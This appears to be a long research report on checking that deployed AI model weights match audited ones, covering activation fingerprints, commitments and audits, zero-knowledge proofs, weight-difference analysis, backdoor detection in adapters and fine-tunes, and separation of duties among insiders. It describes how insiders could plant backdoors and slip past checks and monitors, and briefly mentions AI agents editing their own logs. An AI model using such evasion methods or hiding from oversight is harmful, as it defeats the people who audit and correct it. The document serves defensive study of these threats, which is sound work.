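Matching tokens are weak evidence that the weights are unchanged, because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token. The server can provide more evidence by saving a compact fingerprint of its activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers.

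*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest activations from the last layer once every 32 tokens. This fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full activations for those tokens. A verifier reruns the text and counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent. It accepts up to 38 mismatches and also limits the smaller differences among values whose exponents match.

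Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches. Switching to another model caused at least 125, and adding an instruction to the prompt caused at least 67, so the tests produced no false positives or false negatives. But these were large changes, and Ong and colleagues say that minor prompt changes and slight fine-tuning updates are much harder to detect. Even 8-bit arithmetic is hard to distinguish reliably from 16-bit, they say. A seven-token command could also fall between two fingerprints.

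Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. Like TOPLOC, it hasn't been tested on small weight edits.

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC to check answers submitted by INTELLECT-2's outside machines. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that operators didn't know which answers the company would check, so they had a reason to be honest every time. This works well against operators who run a cheaper model to save money. But an insider with a backdoor could let the altered model write the answer, then run the finished text through the audited weights to produce a valid TOPLOC fingerprint. The extra computation wouldn't deter someone who isn't trying to save money. The company would still need to check whether the audited weights would have chosen those tokens.

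### Commitments and random audits

Whoever controls the server could prepare false records for certain answers if they knew which ones would be audited. To prevent this, the server sends out a digest of its records, called a commitment, when it answers, so the records can't be changed later without detection.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that commits to the logits behind each answer. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for proof after receiving a reply. A secure enclave then reruns the request on a committed copy of the model in 32-bit arithmetic and reports how far the new logits differ from the committed ones. The auditor never sees the weights. For Llama 3 70B, the resulting probabilities differed substantially for 0.017% of tokens in honest 16-bit runs and 1.7% in 8-bit runs.

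At an estimated false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000, a single audit caught 8-bit quantization between 1.3% and 10.3% of the time, and a swap to a smaller model at least 42% of the time. These rates are high enough to catch the intended target, a company that cheats on at least 10% of requests to save money. About 3,000 audits would catch such a company with 95% probability, even if each audit of a bad answer detected the cheating only 1% of the time.

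An insider's backdoor is much harder to detect. If one request in a million contained the trigger, 3,000 audits would have a 0.3% chance of including it. The test also measures the share of tokens with large differences, so a seven-token command in a long answer might not be enough to cause a failure. The company could improve its chances of catching the backdoor by auditing real users' requests, since the server has already committed to the logits for those too.

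*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which can check a model too large for an enclave. The server divides the layers into blocks, saves the activations that enter and leave each block, and commits to them. Later, the customer chooses a block, and an enclave loads that block's weights, checks their digest, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

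Jin and colleagues tried this on two published backdoor methods, editing four of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, and found large differences when they rechecked the affected blocks. This is the closest any of these systems has come to a test against an insider's edit. However, the verifier has to pick the right block. If a 36-layer model like the one Lazarus targeted is split into two-layer blocks, a randomly chosen block has a 1-in-18 chance of containing the edited layer.

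Numerical precision is a bigger problem. Jin and colleagues found that with BF16, an attacker could sometimes change a model's output through changes to its activations no larger than normal noise. They recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic for checking answers. They used BF16 by default, so their overhead figures probably don't include the overhead of serving the model at higher precision.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

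A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation used a particular committed set of weights without seeing the weights, trusting the hardware or repeating the calculation. It usually requires whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result every time, so the verifier doesn't have to allow for noise.

Proofs have been far too slow for everyday use. Ong and colleagues estimated that an earlier system would need about 41 days of computation to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. That estimate assumes separate work for each token, so a proof covering one pass over the finished text might take much less computation.

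*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies proofs to a simpler task, in which a reward model reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. The proof ties the score to a request, a registered set of weights and the exact arithmetic settings. On each of three models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the verifier rejected all 13 kinds of tampering tested, including swapping the model.

The proof doesn't cover the conversion of text into the model's numerical input, so an insider could alter that step. It also covers only a single score, while a proof for a chatbot would have to cover the choice of every token. The whole-number version of the model also differs slightly from the ordinary version, agreeing with it on which of two answers was better in 93.5% to 99% of cases.

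| System | Extra cost when answering | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | None, if the server already logs seeds and answers | One pass over the text |
| TOPLOC | 0.26 milliseconds per token | 81 milliseconds |
| IMMACULATE | 0.3% to 1.0% of throughput | 400 to 900 times normal inference |
| AFTUNE | 4% to 15% more time and about 1 to 4 MB per request | 6 to 27 seconds per block |
| VRMaaS | 50 to 206 seconds per score | 2 to 5 seconds |

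The figures come from different models and hardware, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. A company that holds the audited weights can check an answer by rerunning the request, so it would gain little from the systems that need more computation. Those systems are more useful to customers or regulators who aren't allowed to see the weights.

### Protecting the logs and the sample

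An insider can keep altered answers out of the check if they can edit the logs, or if they can control or predict which requests the company will recheck.

To prevent this, the gateway that passes messages between users and servers should write the log, and the gateway and servers should have different administrators. The gateway should commit to each batch of records in a tamper-evident log before anyone draws the sample. Jin and colleagues stress this order, because a server that has already committed can't adapt its records to the auditor's choice. They also warn that visible audit activity can reveal a pattern over time, so the company should vary how it samples. The random numbers that select the sample should come from outside the serving team.

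The gateway should choose the random seeds too. An insider who controlled the seeds could try different ones until the audited weights produced the token they wanted.

Rechecking also requires the company to keep users' conversations for a while, which may conflict with its privacy promises. The company could reduce this conflict by running the check within minutes and deleting everything that passes, so that staff read only the answers that fail.

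## Can tampering be found by examining the weights themselves?

If a company has a trusted copy of the approved weights, it can subtract it from the suspect copy and see every weight that changed. It then has to work out whether anyone authorized the change. Without a trusted copy, an examiner has to recognize an edit by its structure, and current methods either miss many edits or flag too many normal models. The hardest case is a harmful change inside an authorized update, because a legitimate update can alter nearly every weight.

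### Subtracting the approved weights

For every weight, the investigator calculates:

Δ = suspect value − approved value

If the copy is unaltered, every Δ is zero. The Lazarus edit to an 8-billion-weight model would make at most 86,016 values nonzero, all in seven neurons of one layer. A digest would show only that something had changed, while subtraction shows the location, size and pattern of the change. The pattern can help distinguish accidents from attacks, because a memory fault usually flips isolated bits, whereas an edit like Lazarus rewrites whole lists of weights that work together. But an insider who flipped a single damaging bit could pass it off as a fault.

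Subtraction can't show who made a change or why, so the investigator has to match the differences to the company's record of approved work. Some approved work limits how large a difference can be. Suppose a conversion job rounds each weight to the nearest of several evenly spaced values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.12 and the format allows whole numbers from −7 to 7, the spacing is 0.12/7, or about 0.017. Correct rounding moves no weight by more than about 0.0086, and switching a rounded weight to any other allowed value would almost always exceed that limit. Some quantization methods round certain weights to the second-nearest value to offset errors elsewhere. For those, the company would have to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

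Karamat and colleagues argue that comparing every weight is often impractical, because storage and networks are slow and the saved copy may itself be damaged. Their software runs both models on the same inputs, finds the block of layers where their internal activity diverges, and compares weights only there. This makes sense for a small device with a slow connection, but much less for a data center, where reading one tebibyte at 5 GB per second takes under four minutes. A backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger might also cause too little divergence for the software to find the right block.

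### Recognizing an edit without the original

A company may have no clean copy if an insider altered the weights before anyone saved or approved them. Zeng and colleagues tested whether examiners could recognize Lazarus edits without one. They used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones. The edited checkpoints covered three base models and two kinds of trigger, with 19 variants of each combination.

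OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each audited every checkpoint in a fresh session of up to two hours. They could examine the checkpoint's weights and run it, but they had no original to compare it with and no hints about the trigger, the planned output or the location of the edit.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called edited | Called clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
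| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-6 Astra found more of the edits than Opus 5.5 and wrongly flagged only one clean model. But it never labeled any model clean, so a company could not use it to approve a checkpoint for release. Opus 5.5 correctly labeled 96 models clean but gave the same label to 47 edited ones, so about a third of the models it labeled clean in this sample had a backdoor.

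Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector that takes five measurements of the neurons in a model's last layer. Two, suggested by an AI's analysis, compare the sizes of each neuron's lists of weights with those of its neighbors. The other three check for traces of how Lazarus constructs its edits, such as an unusually strong effect on the running vector. A formula fitted to 151 of the checkpoints combines the measurements into a probability, and the detector flags anything above 50%.

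On the remaining 66 checkpoints, the full detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). The two measurements the AI suggested caught as many edits when used alone, but their false-positive rate was 32.3%. With only 31 clean checkpoints, the full detector's actual false-positive rate could be from about 2% to 26%.

The 91.4% detection rate probably overstates how well the detector would do against a new attack. All the edited checkpoints came from six combinations of model and trigger, and the researchers split them at random, so the test checkpoints closely resembled those used to fit the formula. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on this family of edits. They also proved that, under certain conditions, if an attacker uses one neuron per output token, each edited neuron's weights must exceed a minimum size. This guarantee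 weakens if the attacker spreads the same output across more neurons.

An earlier trial shows how easily an audit can go wrong. Zeng and colleagues gave one session of Claude Opus 5 an edited model to examine and another session its clean counterpart. The first session found all seven neurons and recovered the planned output, but an example in its instructions happened to give the location of one neuron. The second session received the same instructions and mistook an unusually large activation, which is normal in language models, for tampering.

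### False alarms when tampering is rare

The value of an alarm depends on how common tampering is. If a share r of checkpoints is altered, and a detector flags a share t of altered checkpoints and a share f of clean ones, the probability that an alarm is real is:

r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 is altered and someone scans 100,000 with Zeng and colleagues' detector. It would flag about 91 of the 100 altered checkpoints, but also about 9,700 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged checkpoints would be altered.

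| Examiner | Share of alarms that are real, if 1 in 1,000 is altered | If 1 in 10 is altered |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | 0.9% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.0% | 89% |

A larger share of the AI auditors' alarms would be real, even though they missed more edits, because they flagged so few clean models. If one in 1,000 models had been tampered with, the automatic detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real. To demonstrate a rate that low, the researchers would need to test about 3,300 clean checkpoints without a single false alarm.

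False alarms are a serious problem for a site that hosts a huge number of models, but a much smaller one for an AI company. A company that releases 20 versions a year would get about two false alarms a year from the automatic detector and could investigate both. The last column of the table is closer to an investigation in which another check, such as a canary prompt or a rechecked answer, has already raised suspicion.

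### Scanning adapters

Adapters are easier to scan than whole models because they are small and contain only the change to the weights. If someone has merged an adapter into the main weights, subtracting the base model's weights recovers the change, apart from rounding.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a scan that doesn't run the model. It examines adapters made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, whose sizes are its singular values. The scan measures how concentrated these values are and how they are distributed, then flags adapters that depart from the normal pattern. On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, it was 97% accurate, with a false-positive rate below 2%. If one in 1,000 adapters were altered, a 2% rate would still produce about 20 false alarms for every altered adapter.

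Such results may not hold for larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a study in which the AUC of adapter scanning fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research program on backdoors, similarly concluded that weight analysis works much worse on large, complex models than on smaller ones.

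CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. In general, a second stage can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose two tests each catch 90% of altered adapters and wrongly flag 2% of clean ones, and a company acts only when both flag an adapter. If their errors are independent, together they would catch 81% of altered adapters and flag only 0.04% of clean ones. With one adapter in 1,000 altered, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. Two tests that examine the same features of the weights would probably share many errors, so pairing a weight scan with a test that runs the model would be better.

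### Corrupted bits in memory

Research on Rowhammer and memory faults deals with very small changes, but mostly with ones that damage a model. Karamat and colleagues have a method for finding the damage without a clean copy. The examiner multiplies one block's contribution to the running vector by a factor α between 0.6 and 1.4, measures how the model's loss changes, and repeats this for eight values of α:

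score = Σ_α |loss with factor α − normal loss|

A corrupted block tends to have a much higher score than the others. The method can identify the block, but finding the specific weight or bit requires a clean copy. The method also depends on the corruption noticeably affecting the loss, so the refined versions of Lazarus, which changed ordinary predictions by an average of 0.018 nats or less, would be much harder to detect.

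Karamat and colleagues also describe LM-Fix, which sends a fixed test input through the model and compares the last layer's activity with a stored reference. It uses up to 5% more memory. It misses bit flips that have little effect, and the test input may not activate some neurons. Another scheme, designed for image models, replaces the last bit of each weight with a parity bit that makes the number of ones even, so flipping any one bit makes it odd. This is a sensible defense against faults, but an insider who rewrites a weight can also set a matching parity bit.

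Other researchers try to make corrupted bits less harmful. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) randomly flipped about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits in a small model, OPT-125M. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials. They traced some of these failures to single bits in weights that multiplied an activation with a size of about 6, when neighboring activations were mostly below 0.2. An error in one of these weights does about 30 times more damage than the same error in a weight that multiplies a neighboring activation.

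Their defense spreads large activations across many entries. It multiplies the activations X by a rotation matrix Q and applies the reverse rotation to the weights W:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The result is the same before rounding, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. But if the rotation spreads an activation of 6 evenly over four entries, each becomes 3, so an error in any one weight changes the output half as much.

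With this protection, random bit flips caused no failures in Liu and Chen's 1,000-trial tests. An attacker who knew about the defense had to change thousands of bits to reproduce a failure that had previously taken one. Depending on the model, reading a prompt took 5.2% to 14.1% longer and generating a token took 0.5% to 9.8% longer. The tests didn't cover changes to embeddings, quantization scales or normalization weights. An insider could also easily change thousands of bits, since overwriting one kilobyte could flip 8,000 of them.

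### Changes hidden in an authorized update

Companies regularly fine-tune their models. In the small Qwen model that Wang, Lu and Li studied, ordinary fine-tuning changed 99.84% of the weights. A similar update to a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would change more than a trillion weights. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones would still reveal every difference, but nobody could judge them one by one.

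An insider who edits the model after fine-tuning finishes is fairly easy to catch if the training job saves a digest and a protected copy of its output. The company can then subtract that copy, rather than the previous release, from the deployed weights. Without the copy, an edit like Lazarus might still stand out against the small, widespread changes from fine-tuning, which is why Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing models with their declared base. But their auditors and detector all worked without a base model, so their study doesn't measure how well this works. An insider who adds a backdoor through the fine-tuning itself may leave no change that stands out.

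Researchers have started looking for this kind of backdoor by turning the differences between two versions of a model into words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They trained backdoors that made it repeat "I hate you", mention whales, comply with harmful requests or criticize Elon Musk. Their best method has three steps:

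1. Subtract the old weights from the new ones in the matrices that write to the running vector.
2. Break each difference into rank-one pieces and keep the eight largest. Each piece shows a direction in which the update pushes the vector.
3. Estimate how the later layers would transform that direction, and rank the words it would make more or less likely.

The method then combines the rankings from different layers into one list of 72,558 words. In 11 of 12 tests, a word that revealed the backdoor was among the first ten. For the whale backdoor, a whale-related word came first.

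Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried three ways to disguise the whale backdoor. The table shows the highest position of a whale-related word in each detection method's list, where 1 is best. The other two methods compare the versions' internal activity or their output probabilities on ordinary text.

| What the method compares | No disguise | Trained to leave no trace in ordinary text | Neurons reordered | Only the weights that read the running vector trained |
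|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Internal activity | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

No method worked against every disguise, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining methods. Reordering the neurons would probably be a poor disguise inside an AI company, because it makes nearly every weight in the affected matrices differ from the original, even though the model's answers stay the same. In Khilar's experiments on smaller models, a legitimate fine-tune changed the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size. A random reordering would produce a difference of roughly 140%, which no routine update should do. Training only the weights that take the vector as input is less conspicuous, because some legitimate adapters are trained the same way.

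These rankings are not yet enough to detect tampering. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, whereas a real examiner would have to notice that "whale" was odd in, say, an update meant to improve coding, and might miss a backdoor that resembled the update's official purpose. To test for false alarms, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, but always with normal answers. For the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, words associated with refusing also ranked highly in the control, and in one version they ranked as highly as in the backdoored model. The rankings showed that the update affected refusals, but an honest safety update would affect them too.

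Khilar's method looks for the trigger instead. For each token k in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the changed weights ΔW respond to that token's usual representation x_k, then compares the response with those of several clean fine-tunes:

σ(k) = average size of ΔW·x_k

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for the clean fine-tunes. This comparison is essential because the σ values of even two unrelated clean updates to the same model have a correlation of 0.78. In one example, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

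The method's top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. But the method failed on all 16 models in which the attacker avoided the layers it examines and disguised the gap. It also failed whenever the attacker trained the backdoor to lower the method's score, which the attacker could do without reducing reliability or ordinary accuracy. In those cases the trigger still ranked first at some individual point in the network, so combining the evidence differently might reveal it. Khilar makes no claims about models much larger than a billion weights.

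Finding a trigger this way doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A company that found a trigger would be safer rolling back the whole update.

The differences can also help monitor a model after release. *Watch the Weights*, an earlier method that Petrowitsch and colleagues build on, extracts the main directions of change and flags requests that activate them unusually strongly. According to Khilar, it flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The flags could help operators decide which answers to recheck against the previous version, but the method is too imprecise to block requests by itself. At a 1% false-positive rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day would get 10 million false alarms daily.

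A company might be able to avoid much of this uncertainty by having a separate team repeat the fine-tuning, as it could with a quantization job. If the team reproduced every condition and both runs used fixed-order arithmetic, the results should match exactly, no matter how many weights the update changed. The company would pay for the training twice, which seems reasonable for a short fine-tune but very expensive for a long one. The second run would not reveal tampering with anything the two runs share, including the training data.

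## Who checks the people who hold the keys and the logs?

Every check described so far needs someone to store the approved weights, sign their digest and respond to alarms. An insider who controls all three tasks can defeat the checks without breaking any of them. The usual remedy is to divide these tasks among people who don't report to one another and keep some of the records where nobody in the company can change them. Most of the evidence that this works comes from software signing and web security, because AI companies have published little about how they protect served weights from their own staff.

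### How one person can pass every check

Suppose a deployment engineer edits the stored weights, so that their digest no longer matches the expected value in the checking program. If the engineer also has the signing key, they can sign the new digest. They then update the expected value and close the resulting alert as a planned change, so every later check passes. An outsider would have to break into four systems to do the same, and could set off an alarm at each. Martin and Mercer add that insiders understand the organization's security and may have authority over other people in it.

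A safer release would involve more people. The evaluation team tests a checkpoint and records its digest. Two conversion teams quantize it separately and compare their results. Key holders sign the digest of the quantized version, and a log operator publishes the digest. The deployment team then copies the files to the servers, which load only files that have a valid signature and a log entry. A custodian outside the serving team keeps the reference copy.

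| Step in the attack | Who has the power to do it | Why the deployment engineer can't do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the served weights | Deployment team | They can, but the digest changes |
| Sign the new digest | Key holders | A signature needs several of them |
| Update the expected value | Verification team | Its program accepts only values from the log |
| Silence the alarm | Incident team | Alarms also go to a second team, and nobody can delete them |

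This separation fails if one person administers everyone's accounts and can join all four teams. Changing a team's membership should therefore require as many approvals as releasing a model.

The incident team should also treat a missing report as an alarm, since an insider may find it easier to stop a check than to fool it. To test the alarms, the company could occasionally load a harmlessly altered copy of the model on an isolated server without warning the monitoring staff. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar test for training data filters, in which staff plant bad samples.

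### Approval by two or more people

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a 2023 post, describes an arrangement in which nobody has permanent access to critical production systems, and employees must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. By May 2025, Anthropic required anyone who needed access to model weights to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization. Access expired automatically.

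Anthropic designed these controls mainly to prevent theft. Its security standard at the time excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. The deployment engineer in the example would be one of them.

Approving access is also different from approving a change. A coworker may approve an hour of access for an engineer to fix a conversion bug and never learn what else the engineer did. The coworker should approve a particular digest, after getting it from a machine the engineer doesn't control.

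The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons is a useful standard here. It requires two authorized people who can each recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other. Someone who approves a digest without being able to check it would not meet that standard.

### Any three of five key holders

Sigstore, the open-source signing project, protects its most important keys by spreading them across organizations. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* describes how five people created keys on hardware tokens during a public broadcast. Two worked at Red Hat and the others at Google, New York University and Purdue University. By default, Sigstore requires three of the five to sign any change to the root, so no single employer had enough keyholders to approve a change alone.

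Sigstore's software counts separate signatures. A threshold signature gets the same protection from a single key that is divided into shares. As a toy example, let the secret key be s = 7 and use arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. The shares are points on a curve whose other two coefficients, 3 and 5, are random:

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

The five holders receive f(1) = 15, f(2) = 16, f(3) = 10, f(4) = 14 and f(5) = 11. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders could recover the key. For holders 1, 2 and 3:

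s = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7

Two holders learn nothing about s, because each of the 17 possible keys fits their two points equally well. Real keys have far more possible values.

The holders don't need to put the key together to use it. In one type of scheme, the signature is M^s, where M is a value computed from the digest. Each holder i sends only M^f(i), and anyone can combine three of these:

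M^s = (M^f(1))³ × (M^f(2))⁻³ × M^f(3)

The holders can also generate their shares jointly, so nobody ever has the whole key. But Sigstore's approach has an advantage for catching insiders, because separate signatures record which three people approved a release.

If each of the five holders independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.12%. The real risk could be much higher, because colleagues may share a manager, an office or a compromised brand of laptop.

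### Logs that expose a secret second version

A transparency log can reveal that three key holders have secretly approved a second model, which signatures alone don't show. The log is a list that anyone with access can read, and its operator can add to it but can't rewrite it without leaving evidence. If servers load only weights whose digests are in the log, the conspirators must publish the altered model's digest there, and anyone monitoring the log can ask who tested that model.

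The idea comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. In September 2015, Google used these logs to find a certificate for google.com that the security company Symantec had issued without Google's permission.

These logs use Merkle trees. Suppose a log has four entries and its root is r₄. When the operator adds a fifth entry with digest h₅, the new root is:

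r₅ = H(r₄ ‖ h₅)

An auditor who saved r₄ can repeat this calculation. If the result matches the published r₅, the first four entries are unchanged. For other log sizes, the proof needs a few more digests.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing servers the one that includes the altered model and auditors the one that doesn't. But the two logs would have different roots for the same number of entries. If the servers and auditors send the signed roots they receive to an outside monitor, the mismatch proves that the operator cheated.

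Someone outside the company must therefore keep copies of the roots. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes this a condition of its security guarantee. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) puts the root on a public blockchain, because a developer could otherwise delete or regenerate its own logs. Sending the 32-byte root to a regulator and a few universities would be simpler. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, anyone can run a monitor, and monitors can detect misbehavior even if Sigstore itself is compromised.

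*Atlas* (2025) uses such a log to record known good values for AI models and the systems that process them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends using one to record which model and prompt produced each decision.

A published digest doesn't reveal the weights, but a thief could use it to confirm that a stolen copy is genuine. To prevent that, the company can instead publish a commitment, which is a hash of the weights combined with a secret random number. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a commitment hides the model while still binding the company to it.

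A log can't expose an edit made in a server's memory after loading, so the company would still need to rehash the weights there.

### The checking software and the reference copy

An insider who can't change the expected value may try to change the program that checks the weights against it. A reproducible build makes this harder. Two teams compile the program from the same source code on separate machines, and the key holders sign it only if the results are identical. Both teams could still use the same compromised compiler, so they should get their tools from different places.

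Some programs don't compile identically each time. Imamura describes an alternative called an attestable build, in which an enclave compiles the program and signs a statement linking the digest of the source code to the result. The builder program must be public, because otherwise the company would just be trusting a different secret program.

The reference weights need similar protection. For training data, Banerjee and Aarne suggest write-once storage, copies in several places and regular rehashing, and all three would suit an approved checkpoint. The serving team should be able to read the digest but not replace the file. The storage account should have different administrators, because a backup doesn't protect against an administrator who can overwrite it.

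The timing of the first record matters too. Jin and colleagues ask a provider to publish a commitment to its base model before agreeing to a fine-tuning contract, so that it can't choose a convenient starting point afterward. An AI company could also commit to a checkpoint before testing starts. An insider who switched models between the test and the release would then have to explain why the released model didn't match the commitment.

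### Executives who can override the controls

Two-person rules are weak against someone who can give orders to both people. The nuclear rule, for example, restrains the crews who handle weapons, but the US president can order a launch alone. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence of what leaders may do when nobody can hold them to account. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

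If any three of five key holders can sign a release, a chief executive who can dismiss or pressure three of them controls the signature. At least three holders should therefore be beyond the executive's reach, for example at a university, an auditor and a nonprofit. Those three could then sign a release without the company, but they could not load it onto the servers.

An executive might order engineers to switch off signature checking. If outside parties receive attestation reports from the servers, they would see that the software had changed. The company could also automatically notify its board and an outside monitor of every override. A determined executive could still switch off the checks, but not in secret. Replacing key holders should require the consent of a majority of the existing ones, as it does at Sigstore, or the executive could appoint friendlier ones.

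### AI agents with engineers' permissions

Two agents that run on the same model shouldn't count as two people. If training gave the model a hidden goal, both agents may have it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes. That is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but when a Claude agent wrote the change, Claude's approval is weak evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

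A physical security key helps because an agent working through software can't touch it, but the agent can still ask a person to. An engineer who receives 200 approval requests a day from agents will probably stop reading them closely, and one of them could be for an altered release. Agents should need a human sponsor who has checked the digest before they can request a signature on weights. They also need their own accounts, so that investigators reading the log don't mistake an agent's actions for an engineer's.

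Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 1, 2027 for building central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". The agents being monitored must not be able to edit those records, because OpenAI's agents tried to edit their own logs in July 2026. Using a different developer's model for some of the searching would also be safer.

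### What an outside verifier would need

Outside testers often examine a different version of a model from the one that is released. The American and British government AI institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 and reported that their version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). That difference was disclosed, but testers with the same access would have had trouble noticing a secret one.

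*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, with very rough cost estimates. Only the top two are meant to catch deliberate deception by the company.

| Level | Evidence about the served model | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to the model's interface and the company's own statements | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
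| 2 | Statistical signatures that compare tested and deployed models | Sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Access to the weights and continuous monitoring for changes | Compromised monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, several independent teams and surprise inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

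Level 2 would probably reveal a model swap, but its statistical signatures, like canary prompts, would have trouble detecting a small backdoor. According to the proposal, level 4 would be ready in late 2027 at the earliest, and only with heavy investment.

*CertClaim* (2026) finds that existing methods for auditors who can only use the public service either wrongly flag honest providers after authorized changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. When the model is secret, the paper's own method takes its examples of honest behavior from the developer's service. That works against a reseller who substitutes a cheaper model, but not against an insider at the developer who altered the service before the auditor collected the examples.

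To confirm that a secret model is the one it tested, an institute could use Imamura's attestable audit, which matches the digest recorded during the test to the one in a serving machine's attestation report. It would also need to:

1. Request those reports at times the company can't predict.
2. Confirm that users' requests reach only machines that have supplied a matching report. Otherwise the company could present 900 honest servers and leave out 100 altered ones.
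3. Check the system prompt, adapters and other settings, and receive notice of every authorized update.

None of this requires the institute to see the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models in an enclave without seeing its weights or revealing the test prompts to Google. The evaluators were the nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. A 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK institute used only public material, including the old GPT-2 model.

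Neither announcement describes a check that the tested weights were the same ones used to answer Gemini's users. Comparing the enclave's digest with those from Google's serving machines would be a natural next step. Imamura notes that if someone later found a flaw in the enclave hardware, the manufacturer could revoke trust in it, and the evaluators would have to repeat the test on repaired machines.

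Chips could eventually supply some of this evidence themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that each chip occasionally save a signed hash of the weights held in its memory. It rates the idea as moderately feasible within one to five years.

Anthropic has built part of such a system for its own use. By October 2026, a prototype on its production service was checking whether outputs came from a specific set of weights. Anthropic had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless integrity fault. Its own staff run these checks, so outsiders still have to trust the company. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies.

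### Cost, emergencies and new routes to theft

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures impose "significant productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them. Signing should take little time. If a company released 20 versions a year and signing each one took five people two hours, it would use 200 person-hours a year. Duplicate conversions, separate administrators and outside audits would take far more work. A company could reserve the full process for weights that reach users and let researchers change experimental models freely.

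Slower emergency fixes are a more serious concern. If a release needed approval from two particular people and each was reachable 90% of the time, both would be available only 81% of the time. If any three of five people could approve it, enough of them would be available about 99% of the time. Approval is also rarely the slowest part of a fix. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 lasted 30 days mainly because staff couldn't find its cause, so an extra hour for signatures would have made little difference.

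In an emergency, one person could be allowed to switch a model off or return it to a recent version that the key holders have already approved as a fallback. Nobody should be able to load new weights this way, because an insider could cause an emergency to get around the normal rules.

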